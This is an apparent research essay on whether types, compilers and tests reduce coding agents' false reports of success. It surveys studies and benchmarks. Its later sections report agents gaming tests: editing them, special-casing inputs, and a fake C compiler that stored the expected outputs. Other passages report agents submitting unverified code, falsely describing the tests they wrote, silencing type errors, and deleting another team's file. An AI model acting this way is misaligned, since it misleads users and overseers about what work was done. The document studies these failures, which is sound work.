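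Earlier feedback was more focused, with an average of 5.5 messages per error report, compared with 13.8 when the compiler waited for the whole file. The method reported errors a median of 3 lines after the spot the compiler would eventually mark, compared with 89 lines when waiting for the end of the file.

The programs that matter for false success are those that compile but don't work. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results for the seven models.

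| Task and feedback | Did not compile | Compiled but failed tests | Passed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, no feedback | 62.2% | 13.2% | 24.5% |
| Translation, feedback after each attempt | 18.6% | 31.6% | 49.8% |
| Translation, feedback during generation too | 12.7% | 34.8% | 52.4% |
| Changed libraries, no feedback | 69.5% | 2.1% | 28.3% |
| Changed libraries, feedback after each attempt | 22.9% | 7.9% | 69.3% |
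| Changed libraries, feedback during generation too | 13.6% | 12.9% | 73.6% |

Compiler feedback greatly increased the number of working programs, but it also increased the number that compiled and were wrong, as in the small hand check of C programs. Whether this means more false success depends on what the agent would have done otherwise. An agent that never compiled its translations and always reported success would report it falsely in 75% of its runs. If it had both kinds of feedback and reported success only after a clean build, it would do so in 35% of its runs. An agent that compiled once, made no repairs and reported every failed build would falsely report success in only 13% of its runs, but it would finish far less work.

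In the experiment, the harness decided when to compile and when to stop, and nobody asked the models to report on their work. The method could change a report only indirectly, by changing whether the code compiles. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues suggest letting coding agents decide when to use the method, which would make it an optional check, but these agents are hypothetical.

### Training on compiler messages

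A harness can make an agent respond to compiler errors in a particular run. Training might instead make the model more inclined to seek them out and fix them. Yifan Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes rewarding a model after each step according to what these tools report. With the weights from the paper's worked examples, the reward is

reward = 0.5 × (errors removed) + 0.4 × (gain in safety) + 0.1 × (gain in confidence) − 0.5 × (tool failure)

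Safety and confidence are scores from 0 to 1. Safety measures whether an edit is ready to apply, and confidence measures how certain it is that the tool has found the code the agent meant. The last term is 1 if the tool reports a failure, such as an edit that conflicts with other changes, and 0 otherwise. In one example, an agent renames a function. Errors fall from five to two, safety rises from 0 to 1 and confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.94, so the reward is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024 = 1.924. In another, nothing improves and the edit causes a conflict, so the reward is −0.5.

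An agent can't increase its total reward by repeatedly creating an error and fixing it, because it loses 0.5 for the first step and regains 0.5 for the second. But it would get the same 0.5 for silencing an error as for fixing it. In Python, it could do this by adding the comment `# type: ignore` to the faulty line. Zhang intends the reward to supplement a separate one for completing the task, which could penalize such tricks if its tests were good enough.

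Zhang proves that the reward is never negative when every component improves or stays the same. The paper reports no training run, so there is no evidence yet that the reward makes agents better at programming. The reward also ignores what the agent tells its user, so a model could learn to leave fewer errors in its code and still describe unfinished work as complete. To train for honest reports, a developer would have to compare the agent's final message with the check results and reward the model when they agree, including when both show a failure.

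## Comparisons of agents across programming languages

Developers who wonder whether types help their agents usually need to decide which language to use. The obvious way to decide is to give agents the same kind of work in several languages and compare the results. Four such comparisons appeared in 2026, using a toy version of Git, two larger programs, programming-contest problems, and bug reports from real projects. All four measured cost or correctness. None counted false reports of success, although the session records in one show how often agents submitted work without having seen it pass.

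### A small version of Git in 15 setups

In *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* (March 2026), Endoh had Claude Code write a simplified version of Git. The agent implemented four commands from a written specification in the first stage and added four more in the second. Endoh provided a test script for each stage and told the agent in the prompt to make sure it passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did both stages 20 times in each of 15 setups: 13 languages, plus Python with mypy in strict mode and Ruby with the type checker Steep. This made 600 runs, counting each stage separately.

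| Setup (selection) | Average time, both stages | Average cost | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 73 s | $0.36 | 219 |
| Python | 75 s | $0.38 | 235 |
| JavaScript | 81 s | $0.39 | 248 |
| Go | 102 s | $0.50 | 324 |
| Rust | 114 s | $0.54 | 303 |
| Python with mypy | 125 s | $0.57 | 326 |
| TypeScript | 133 s | $0.62 | 310 |
| Lua | 144 s | $0.58 | 398 |
| Haskell | 174 s | $0.74 | 224 |
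| Ruby with Steep | 187 s | $0.84 | 304 |

Endoh concludes that statically typed languages were 1.4 to 2.6 times slower and more expensive than Ruby, the fastest language. The upper end of that range comes from Ruby with Steep. Haskell, the slowest language with static types built in, took 2.4 times as long as Ruby. Three dynamically typed languages, Perl, Scheme and Lua, took 1.8 to 2.0 times as long as Ruby, which was longer than Go, Rust and Java took. The table is therefore clearer evidence that Ruby, Python and JavaScript were cheap for this agent than that static types were expensive. Some of the gap also comes from project setup, because several of the slower languages need configuration files. In the second stage, when those files already existed, OCaml was only 18% slower than Ruby.

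Adding type checkers to Python and Ruby allows a fairer comparison, because the language stays the same. Mypy made the Python runs 1.6 times as long in the first stage and 1.7 times in the second. Steep made the Ruby runs 3.2 and 2.0 times as long. The agents with mypy also wrote 39% more code and went back and forth with the model more often, about 12 times instead of 7 in the second stage. Endoh suspects that Steep slowed the runs more than mypy did because the model's training data included less of it.

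All of the runs with plain Python and plain Ruby passed, so the checkers had no failures to prevent. Endoh admits that code the tests never ran could still contain type errors, but argues that an agent prone to type errors would make logic errors about as often, so a type checker would still miss many errors. However, the proportion of type errors to logic errors varied a great deal with the task in the study behind GitHub's 94% figure. Endoh acknowledges a possible bias toward Ruby and agrees that static types may do better in larger projects.

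### A correct complaint that looked like an error

Only three of the 600 runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell. Endoh suggested that difficult features such as Rust's ownership rules might add to the agent's work. In the log of one Rust failure, the agent said the tests were wrong. Every other Rust trial passed, so Endoh took this for a hallucination.

Dan Luu, a programmer who has written a series of posts about flawed benchmarks, investigated the failures in a 2026 post. One test used a path that was one directory too high, where there was no program to run. The first agent working in Go got around this by creating a link there to its own program. After that, the test ran that Go program regardless of which language was being tested. The Rust failures came before the link existed. When Luu rescored the Rust programs using the correct path, all of them passed.

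The agent that blamed the tests was therefore probably right. The later Rust trials, which had seemed to prove it wrong, passed that test using somebody else's code. Anyone counting false reports in these logs could have made the same mistake and counted an accurate complaint as false.

Two other tests could not detect the fault they were written for. One was supposed to check that a new commit (a saved change in Git) recorded the right predecessor, but its author had written "pass" in both branches of the condition, so it passed as long as the commit command ran. Luu also found that many of the programs left out large parts of the specification and still passed every test. The prompt had asked agents to implement the specification, so any agent that said it had done so in one of these runs would have been wrong, even though the benchmark counted the run as a success. Luu doesn't say how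 many of these programs were written in each language. The near-perfect pass rates are therefore weak evidence that agents were equally reliable in all 15 setups, and the times and costs may partly reflect how much of the specification each agent skipped.

### Larger programs

Luu then compared a wide range of languages, including Rust, C, PHP, Clojure and assembly, on harder tasks. The agent was Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, run at medium and ultra effort.

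In the first task, agents received the public specification of Zstd, a compression format, and had to write a complete decoder. They had no internet access and could not see the tests. At medium effort, the dynamic languages as a group scored higher and cost less than the static ones. At ultra effort, the results were mixed. A couple of static languages had the best results, and static languages outnumbered dynamic ones among the better results.

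The second task was to rebuild Pandoc, which converts documents between formats. This time agents had a large set of tests to work with, and Luu scored their work on a separate set they hadn't seen. Most ultra runs took more than 12 hours. Again, whether a language was static or dynamic made little difference to its score or cost. In both tasks, popular languages tended to do better than obscure ones.

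The Zstd task is especially relevant because the agents started without a test suite, which is when a compiler should help most. At medium effort, the agents did worse in statically typed languages than in dynamically typed ones. This is weak evidence against a large benefit from types, because it comes from one task and one model, and the agents could write their own tests. It is still more informative than another tie on a task where every agent could check its work against the answers.

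One fault accounts for much of Clojure's poor result. At medium effort, 36 of the 40 Clojure decoders failed tests because they used a conversion that stops with an error on byte values from 128 to 255. At ultra effort, only 5 of 40 failed for this reason. Running the decoder on data containing such bytes would have exposed the error, so the agents at medium effort evidently finished without doing that. Luu did not record what these agents told their users, but if they said the decoder was complete, nearly all of those reports were false.

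Luu's scores also don't reflect memory errors, which strict languages are designed to prevent. Two programs with the same score can therefore differ greatly in memory safety, even if both are in statically typed languages. In the Pandoc task, a quick search by another agent found memory errors in every C program and all but one of the C++ programs. In one of them, a table cut off partway through could make the program read memory it should not touch, where ordinary Rust code would stop with an error. Luu estimates that repairing these faults would make the C and C++ versions considerably more expensive than the Rust one. The same kind of search found no errors in the Zstd decoders.

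Luu acknowledges several weaknesses in the experiment. Coding agents built most of it, and Luu had them fix more than 100 problems, counting each affected language separately. Rust agents at first had no access to Rust's standard formatting and style tools, some languages had outdated compilers, and agents asked for assembly wrote C and had a compiler translate it. Luu found another problem with every minute of looking, so there are probably more. Luu has not published the code. Before seeing any results, Luu estimated a 60% chance that static languages would do somewhat better at ultra effort, but afterwards judged that guess more likely wrong than right.

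In a third task, agents had to implement a board game whose printed rules are ambiguous and in places misleading. They scored roughly zero in every language. When an agent can't work out what the user wants, a compiler can't check whether the code does it.

### What the extra compile errors bought

Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, used much smaller problems but recorded far more about how agents worked. They had five models each attempt 100 programming contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for a total of 2,000 sessions. The tests were the same in all four languages, and the agents could read them and run them with a single command. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent that no other tests mattered and that it should submit as soon as these passed. Each session could last up to 40 turns or ten minutes.

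| Model | Python | Java | Rust | OCaml | OCaml tokens relative to Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 84% | 82% | 86% | 62% | 1.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 84% | 79% | 84% | 77% | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 97% | 99% | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 1.28 |

The percentages are the share of sessions in which the agent had a program that passed every test at some point. They seem to leave out sessions that timed out before the model had produced anything, since GLM has 100% in Python even though 26 of its 100 sessions timed out. Apart from Gemma in OCaml, the rates differ little between languages. The last column is an estimate that compares token use on the same problems, and the higher token use in OCaml is statistically clear for every model.

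For the three openly available models, a typical session used 6,706 tokens in OCaml and 2,548 in Python. Most of the extra tokens went into getting the program to work rather than into writing a longer one, since the typical finished program was 272 tokens long in OCaml and 190 in Python.

Wu and colleagues tested every version of the program that an agent had saved. Of Gemma's failed attempts in OCaml, 92% were compile errors and 8% were wrong answers. When it was stuck, it most often saved an exact copy of an earlier failed attempt. On one problem, it failed 14 times in a row with the same type errors before it identified the mistake. The algorithm it had been using all along then passed every test.

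In that session, the compiler's errors kept the agent working but did not improve its algorithm. They made it correct mistakes in OCaml that it might never have made in Python. The same seems to be true more widely. When Gemma got from a stuck state to a working program in OCaml, it did so 60% of the time by fixing a specific bug. In Python, its breakthroughs were split about equally between writing new code, filling in a plan, fixing bugs and speeding the program up. Even with all these repairs, Gemma had a lower success rate in OCaml than in any other language. The other models did about as well in OCaml as in Python, at a higher price.

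Strictness alone doesn't explain the extra work in OCaml, because Rust's compiler is at least as strict. On an average problem, fixing errors took 42% of Gemma's steps in OCaml, 6% in Rust and 7% in Python. For Qwen the shares were 38%, 12% and 9%. The models were probably trained on far less OCaml. A public collection of code that Wu and colleagues use as a guide contains about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust and even less OCaml.

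Java is therefore the better test of static typing, since models have had about as much training in it as in Python. Four of the five models used 18% to 34% more tokens in Java, and for Gemma the difference could have been chance. Success rates in Java ranged from five percentage points lower than in Python to four points higher. Java differs from Python in many other ways, but a large benefit from its compiler should have appeared in these results unless the tests were already catching the same errors. They probably were, because the agents could see every test, so an agent that made a type error in Python would see a test fail and fix the error.

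### Submitting without seeing a pass

The prompt in this experiment told agents to submit only once the tests passed, so submitting a program amounts to claiming that it works. Wu and colleagues do not give a total for wrong submissions, but for the three open models they report how many sessions ended in a submission and in how many the agent saw every test pass. If the first number is larger, the difference is the minimum number of sessions in which the agent submitted without ever seeing every test pass.

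| Model | Python | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: submitted / saw a pass | 82 / 68 | 82 / 81 | 78 / 66 | 49 / 57 |
| Qwen: submitted / saw a pass | 82 / 82 | 77 / 77 | 81 / 81 | 71 / 71 |
| GLM: submitted / saw a pass | 74 / 70 | 77 / 77 | 77 / 75 | 76 / 76 |

By this measure, at least 18 Python submissions, 14 in Rust, 1 in Java and none in OCaml came from agents that had not seen the program pass. The Python and Rust counts are close, even though Rust has a strict compiler and Python has no compile-time type check. In 44 sessions, agents using Gemma wrote a correct program without ever seeing it pass, and in 43 of those they never ran the test command. Many of the unsupported submissions may therefore have been correct by luck, but a user can't distinguish these from false reports of success.

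At least one submission was wrong. Gemma had a Python program that passed every test, but broke it while trying to speed it up in case it was too slow. It repaired the program, broke it again and submitted the broken version. Gemma kept making changes after the program had passed, whereas Encore's argument assumes that an agent stops when the checks find no more problems. A harness that ran the tests at submission would have caught the error.

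The OCaml results offer some support for the idea that compile errors stop an agent from declaring success. Gemma submitted in only 49 OCaml sessions, and the other 51 ran out of time or turns, apparently because it kept trying to fix code that wouldn't compile. But Qwen seems to have been just as persistent in Python, where its 18 unsubmitted sessions all timed out and its submissions match its observed passes exactly. Failing tests and a clear instruction seem to have been enough to keep Qwen from submitting bad code, with or without a compiler.

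The agents could see the tests, which limits how far these results apply to ordinary work, where the user's tests rarely cover the whole task. Wu and colleagues consider this setup realistic because programmers don't hide their tests from agents, but Luu objects that it produces brittle code. In the Pandoc task, some agents passed every visible test with programs that were useless on other input, and telling them that hidden tests existed improved their programs. Contest problems are also short and self-contained, so they offer few chances for mistakes like the missed line in the shop's receipt code, which depended on a definition in another file.

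### Bug reports from real projects

Evil Martians analyzed public benchmarks that test agents on existing projects in ten languages: TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Ruby, PHP, Go, Rust, Java, C and C++. The agent gets a real project and a description of a problem, and hidden tests check whether its change solves the problem. The firm also did 24 runs of its own in Ruby on Rails and Rust, separate from the 104 runs of one Rails application described earlier.

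Nazarova reports that, at the same task difficulty, agents solved about 65% of tasks in both typed and dynamic languages, and 67% in Python alone. Agents did no better in TypeScript than in plain JavaScript on any of three benchmarks after the firm corrected tasks labeled with the wrong language.

The tie is a more useful result than Endoh's, because the tasks come from mature projects and agents fail often enough for a difference to show. The number of tasks determines how large a difference the tie rules out. One of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual, has 300 tasks from 42 projects, according to SWE-bench. SWE-bench's *Multilingual leaderboard* lists between 12 and 44 tasks per language, with JavaScript and TypeScript combined into one group of 43. One run of each task on this benchmark alone would give a margin of error of about 11 points on the difference between typed and dynamic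 languages. For TypeScript against JavaScript, the margin would be nearly 30 points even if the 43 tasks were split evenly between them. Combining benchmarks and models narrows these margins, but rerunning the same 43 tasks doesn't make them more representative of JavaScript and TypeScript in general.

Evil Martians found that agents ran `tsc`, TypeScript's compiler, in only one TypeScript run out of ten. Installing Claude Code's language server plugin didn't change much, because the agents made their edits in ways that bypassed it. In the earlier formula, r is the chance that the checker's output reaches the model in time, and setting it to 0.1 removed nearly all of the checker's benefit. A project's build or test command may also check types, so the real value of r could be higher. Even so, the tie between TypeScript and JavaScript was mostly between agents that didn't check types and agents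 that couldn't, so it is weak evidence of the effect TypeScript's checker would have if a harness always ran it.

This explanation doesn't work for Rust, Go or Java, where an agent has to compile its code to run it. Those languages were in the typed group, which tied with the dynamic group. If their compilers prevented many failures that agents in dynamic languages couldn't otherwise catch, the typed group should have done better, unless its tasks were harder in a way the adjustment for difficulty missed.

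Type errors took up less than 1% of the agents' time. One agent spent 13 minutes on a single check in a web browser, which was longer than agents spent on all the Ruby type errors in twelve Rails runs. Nazarova presents this as evidence that types matter little. It does show that type errors were not a major obstacle, but the time spent on them is a poor measure of how useful a type checker is. An agent that fixes a type error in five seconds may have prevented a failure that would have reached the user. The figure would also be low if agents rarely ran the checker.

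### What differs besides the type system

The tie holds only "at the same task difficulty", and the raw results show why this adjustment is necessary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, solved 63% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are all in Python, and 43% in SWE-bench Multilingual, which has none in Python. This 20-point gap can't be attributed to Python's type system, because the two benchmarks contain different tasks.

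It is hard to adjust for task difficulty without also removing some of the language's effect. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a benchmark with 2,132 tasks in eight languages, has people sort the tasks into three difficulty levels. Their rating of a Rust task may already allow for help from the Rust compiler, which would hide part of the effect being measured. Measuring difficulty by the share of agents that solve each task would be worse. If types made every TypeScript task a little easier for agents, those tasks would be rated as easier, and the adjustment would remove the benefit.

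Training data favors some languages over others, and Python most of all. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) says the company dropped the benchmark partly because models had seen its material in training. A model that has memorized a fix doesn't need a type checker, which inflates Python results from that benchmark. Familiarity also affects typed languages unequally, as OCaml's results show, so their average depends on which ones a researcher includes.

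Agents also sometimes work in a language other than the one assigned. In the contest problems, GPT-5.5 ran Python code on 27% of the problems it had to solve in OCaml, 19% of those in Rust and 18% of those in Java. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent 23 turns on one OCaml problem working out the answer in Python, then wrote an OCaml program that passed on the first attempt. In these nominally typed sessions, the agents did much of their thinking in a dynamic language, where they could try out an idea without first getting code to compile.

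*SWE-PolyBench* (2025), an Amazon benchmark, covers four languages but draws on only 21 projects, so its results for each language also depend on the character of the projects chosen. If one language's tasks come mainly from a web framework with an excellent test suite and another's from a sprawling collection of tools, the benchmark partly compares those projects.

The maturity of the projects may also put typed languages at a disadvantage in these comparisons. The compiler has already let through any fault reported in a long-established Rust project, so types usually can't reveal it. In a JavaScript project, a type checker might have caught some of the reported faults years ago. The typed tasks would then contain more faults in logic, which the checker doesn't help to diagnose. It can still catch new errors that the agent makes while fixing the old one, but a typical fix is too small to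 introduce many. In the sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks used for METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the reference solutions changed an average of about 17 lines. A change that small seldom requires the agent to update dozens of places across a project, which is where the case for a type checker is strongest.

Finally, the agents had tests in nearly every condition. Established projects come with test suites that the agent can run, and Endoh's agents and the agents solving contest problems were told to pass the tests supplied. These comparisons therefore estimate what types add for an agent that already has tests. In the earlier example with invented figures, types added about a fifth as much for an agent with tests as for one without. The tie may not hold in projects with few tests.

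### Equal solve rates, different reports

Because a solve rate treats admitted and unadmitted failures alike, even a perfect comparison would leave the question of false success open. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks in each of two languages, with these invented results:

| | Solved | Failed, and the agent said so | Failed, and the agent reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic language | 65 | 5 | 30 |
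| Typed language | 65 | 20 | 15 |

Agents solve 65% of tasks in both languages, but users of the typed language receive half as many false reports of success. This could happen if the compiler found faults that the agent could not fix but honestly reported. The typed language could just as easily have twice as many false reports if a clean build made agents overconfident.

A higher solve rate doesn't guarantee fewer false reports. An agent working in a typed language might solve 75 of 100 tasks and still report success on all 25 failures. An agent that solves only 65 but admits 15 of its 35 failures would make 20 false reports. A developer who reviews every change carefully may prefer the first agent, but the second is better for someone who relies on the closing message.

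The count of solved tasks also overstates how much work is finished. METR asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and the maintainers would not have merged many of them. An agent that calls such a change ready misleads its user, but the task still counts as solved. Typed and dynamic languages could differ in how often agents make these false claims, and none of the four comparisons would detect the difference.

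## What test suites add and how agents pass them wrongly

The tests in the cross-language comparisons may have caught many of the faults that a type checker would have found. But the overlap is partial, because tests run the code only on chosen inputs and type checkers check just the kinds of values it uses.

### A fault for each kind of check

In *agentic testing* (2026), Luu describes a fault that a type checker has no way of noticing. The compression format Zstd sometimes requires a program to combine two bytes into one number. The correct calculation and the one that many agents wrote differ by a single character:

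```rust
byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00   // correct
byte1 + (byte2 << 8) | 0x7F00   // wrong
```

Here `<< 8` multiplies by 256, and `0x7F00` is 32,512. The `|` operator combines the binary digits of two numbers without carrying, so it sometimes gives the same answer as addition. Both lines take whole numbers and produce a whole number, so Rust compiles either one. If both bytes are 0, both lines give 32,512. If the second byte is 1, the correct line gives 32,768 and the wrong one still gives 32,512. A test exposes the fault unless the second byte is 0 or 128, but a hurried author is likely to choose 0.

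The reverse case is a mistake on a line that no test runs. Suppose the shop charges more for delivery to Iceland:

```python
def with_delivery(price: int, country: str) -> int:
    if country == "IS":
        return price + "20"
    return price + 5
```

If every test uses a British address, they all pass, but the program crashes on its first Icelandic order. The type checker mypy reports `Unsupported operand types for + ("int" and "str")` without running the function. A test with an Icelandic address would also find the fault, but somebody would have to think to write it.

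### What a pass means

How much a passing test proves depends on who wrote it and whether the agent could see it.

If people wrote the tests beforehand and the agent can read them, a pass means the code gives the expected answers on those inputs. This is good evidence that the code is correct if the agent wrote general code, but much weaker evidence if it tailored the code to the expected answers. An agent with permission to edit the tests can also pass by changing them.

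If the agent writes the tests, a pass means the code matches the agent's understanding of the task. An agent that thinks the shop should subtract the delivery charge will write a test that expects 12 to become 7, and the test will pass.

An agent can't tailor its code to hidden tests, so passing them is better evidence that the code is correct than passing visible ones. But hidden tests don't give the agent errors to fix, so they can't prompt it to keep working. They help the person who receives the code. If the harness starts returning hidden test failures to the agent, those tests gradually become visible.

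### The tests agents write for themselves

The faulty Zstd calculation comes from an experiment on whether advice about testing helps. Luu had Codex agents with GPT-5.6 Sol implement Zstd in Rust, the same task as in the comparison of languages, using 26 versions of the prompt. One version gave no advice. Others told the agent to write its tests first, try random inputs, use a particular testing library, audit its own code, or prove properties of the program with a formal tool. One just added "Make no mistakes." Four further conditions supplied a skill, a file of instructions the agent can open. Luu ran each condition 80 times at each of two effort levels and scored it by the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

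Agents with no advice scored well above average, and no condition was far ahead of the rest. The highest score went to a short skill, which Luu wrote in about two minutes, that asked for checks on inputs where a likely mistake would change the result. Luu warns against reading much into the order. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher than no advice, although the agents behaved the same way in both conditions.

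The agents had trouble choosing useful tests, whatever prompt they were given. Zstd can split data into four streams, and some agents tested this with four identical streams, so a program that mixed up the streams still passed. Zstd also reverses the order of some data, and some agents tested this with a palindrome. Agents told to write tests first wrote twice as many as usual, but they left out the hard cases more often and scored below average.

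Agents had similar problems with other techniques. Those with formal tools mostly proved simple facts about arithmetic that had never been a source of bugs, and some of their proofs assumed the statement they were supposed to prove. Agents told to compare separate implementations tended to write the same code twice, with the same bug in both copies. In random testing, most inputs were invalid and failed the program's first checks. Agents generated random data with a realistic structure in only 10 of 160 runs, and they found real bugs in about half of those.

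These programs were all in Rust, so the experiment shows how much can go wrong after a strict compiler accepts the code. A later version of the post, *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, reports that agents at the higher effort level could generally get their own tests to pass. Many of the faulty programs therefore probably had a clean build and a passing test suite. An agent could have cited both in its closing message, though Luu scored only the programs, not the messages. Forty runs of each condition on an email protocol gave similar results. However, the main experiment used only one model, and Luu finds that agents test much better when a person looks at their work and adds a few sentences of guidance.

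Agents can also misreport the tests they write. Jamie Brandon, a programmer who discussed the experiment with Luu, asked agents for snapshot tests, which compare a program's output with a saved copy. The agents wrote ordinary tests but said they had written snapshot tests.

Agents often add tests in real projects. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. Tests changed in 60.1% of the pull requests with signs of a coding agent and 59.4% of the others, but these totals combine projects that differ in how much they test and how much they use agents. Within the same project and for changes of similar size, the odds of a change to the tests were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part. If 60% of a project's pull requests without an agent changed tests, about 71% of those with an agent would.

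The agents' pull requests more often added tests and less often modified or deleted existing ones. That could become a problem when a program's intended behavior changes, because old tests may then check the wrong thing or nothing useful. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst with tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behavior. Agents that rely on errors to decide what to fix get no signal from a passing test.

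More tests don't necessarily run more of the code. Dipongkor and colleagues found that agents' tests increased the share of new lines under test in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests that changed both code and tests. Milanese and colleagues found no difference between agents and people in how well tests covered new code. But all the pull requests in their study had passed a developer's review, and developers may have written some of the tests in the agents' group.

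### Unfinished work that passes hidden tests

Tests written by people and hidden from the agent avoid most of these weaknesses, but they still measure only what their authors decided to test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared such tests with human review in its August 2025 *Research Update*. It gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged none ready to merge.

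Only 4 of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting, code style or types. One had a fault in its main functionality that the maintainers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to get code that passed the tests ready to merge, compared with 1.3 hours for the original developers to do a task from scratch.

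The 2025 evidence is limited because it covers only four submissions, from the now outdated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to two projects with unusually high standards. In METR's 2026 study, however, maintainers rejected many changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, which suggests that the gap was not specific to that model or to METR's reviewers. A harness could have used formatting and type checkers to report some of the problems in the 2025 submissions automatically, but those tools can't check whether documentation is clear.

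### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent may also pass a test in a way that clearly defeats the test's purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good result by exploiting a flaw in how the work is measured. It is hard to count because, when it goes undetected, it looks the same as a correct solution.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made honest success impossible by altering tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written request. For instance, an agent might have to write a function that recognizes prime numbers but face a test requiring that 7 not be prime. The instructions told agents to follow the request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed had therefore cheated, usually by editing the tests or adding a special case for the tested input.

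GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real projects when one expected result was wrong, but on only 2.9% of similar tasks from programming contests. On contest problems whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest one. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them without hurting performance on ordinary tasks, though some agents cheated in other ways.

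Those models date from 2025. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested newer ones on programming problems with one faulty test, which agents could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Agents using GPT-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone, but 94% cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see such a cheat.

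The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows a similarly wide range of cheating rates across 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model (selection) | Runs in which the agent cheated |
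|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than test gaming. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was using. The table is more useful as evidence that the choice of model matters than as an estimate of how often an agent will cheat on a project's tests.

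Nobody has a good estimate of how often agents tamper with tests in everyday work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents, and an automatic classifier labeled 45 of its 3,607 reports (1.2%) as test tampering. The reports are unverified and include only tampering that a user noticed and wrote about.

Researchers can count cheating reliably by planting opportunities for it in a benchmark. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable shortcuts to ordinary programming tasks, so a program can record when an agent takes one without a person or another model having to judge.

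### Passing the visible tests with code that doesn't fit together

An agent's code may pass visible tests and fail hidden ones because it works in fewer situations than the task required. Most such failures are probably not cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn to cheat, states that such a result "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking."

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the two scores the "reward hacking gap", but its results support the milder interpretation. Its 30 large tasks, in C, Python and Go, range from reading a data format to building an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined the same features. One agent's database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables and it could group results,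 but it couldn't group by a column that came from a join.

Agents nearly always scored highly on the visible tests. Claude Code's scores on the hidden tests were 43 to 48 percentage points lower. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap tended to grow by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare.

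The most extreme exploit was in a task to write a C compiler. The agent's program stored the expected outputs for the visible tests and compiled nothing. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that controlled the run discarded the real compiler because the fake one scored higher.

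### More repair and more pressure

A stronger check reveals more faults for an agent to repair, but it also gives the agent more reason to pass by any means available. Zhong and colleagues measured both effects by letting agents submit up to ten times, with feedback on failed tests. Averaged across their models, this raised the success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

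The increase in cheating is larger, but it applies only to tasks with impossible tests. If a share q of a developer's tasks has such tests, feedback would add 3 × (1 − q) solutions and 5 × q cheats per 100 tasks. The solutions outnumber the cheats as long as q is below 37.5%, and few projects can have that many wrong tests. But a cheat that nobody notices may do far more damage than a failure the user knows about. If one cheat does as much harm as ten solutions do good, feedback is worthwhile only when q is below about 6%.

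Even that calculation may be too favorable, because agents could see the tests in the ordinary tasks and some of the additional solutions may have been cheats too. The fake compiler shows that an agent may also cheat when the tests are sound but hard to pass.

In the earlier formula, making a check compulsory raises r, the chance that the agent sees its errors in time, but may lower k, the chance that it repairs them properly. The benefit depends on r × k, so if the agent goes from seeing half its errors to seeing all of them, it will still make fewer false reports unless k falls by at least half. The remaining false reports will be harder to spot because each comes with a passing check. The same applies to type checkers, where an agent under pressure can use an escape hatch.

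Vaid's experiment suggests that k could fall a long way for some models. Among agents with no teammate's work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when they were not. A harness that keeps the agent from finishing until the tests pass implies much the same thing. The effect of a binding check may therefore depend on whether agents are also told that the tests can be wrong and that the request takes priority.

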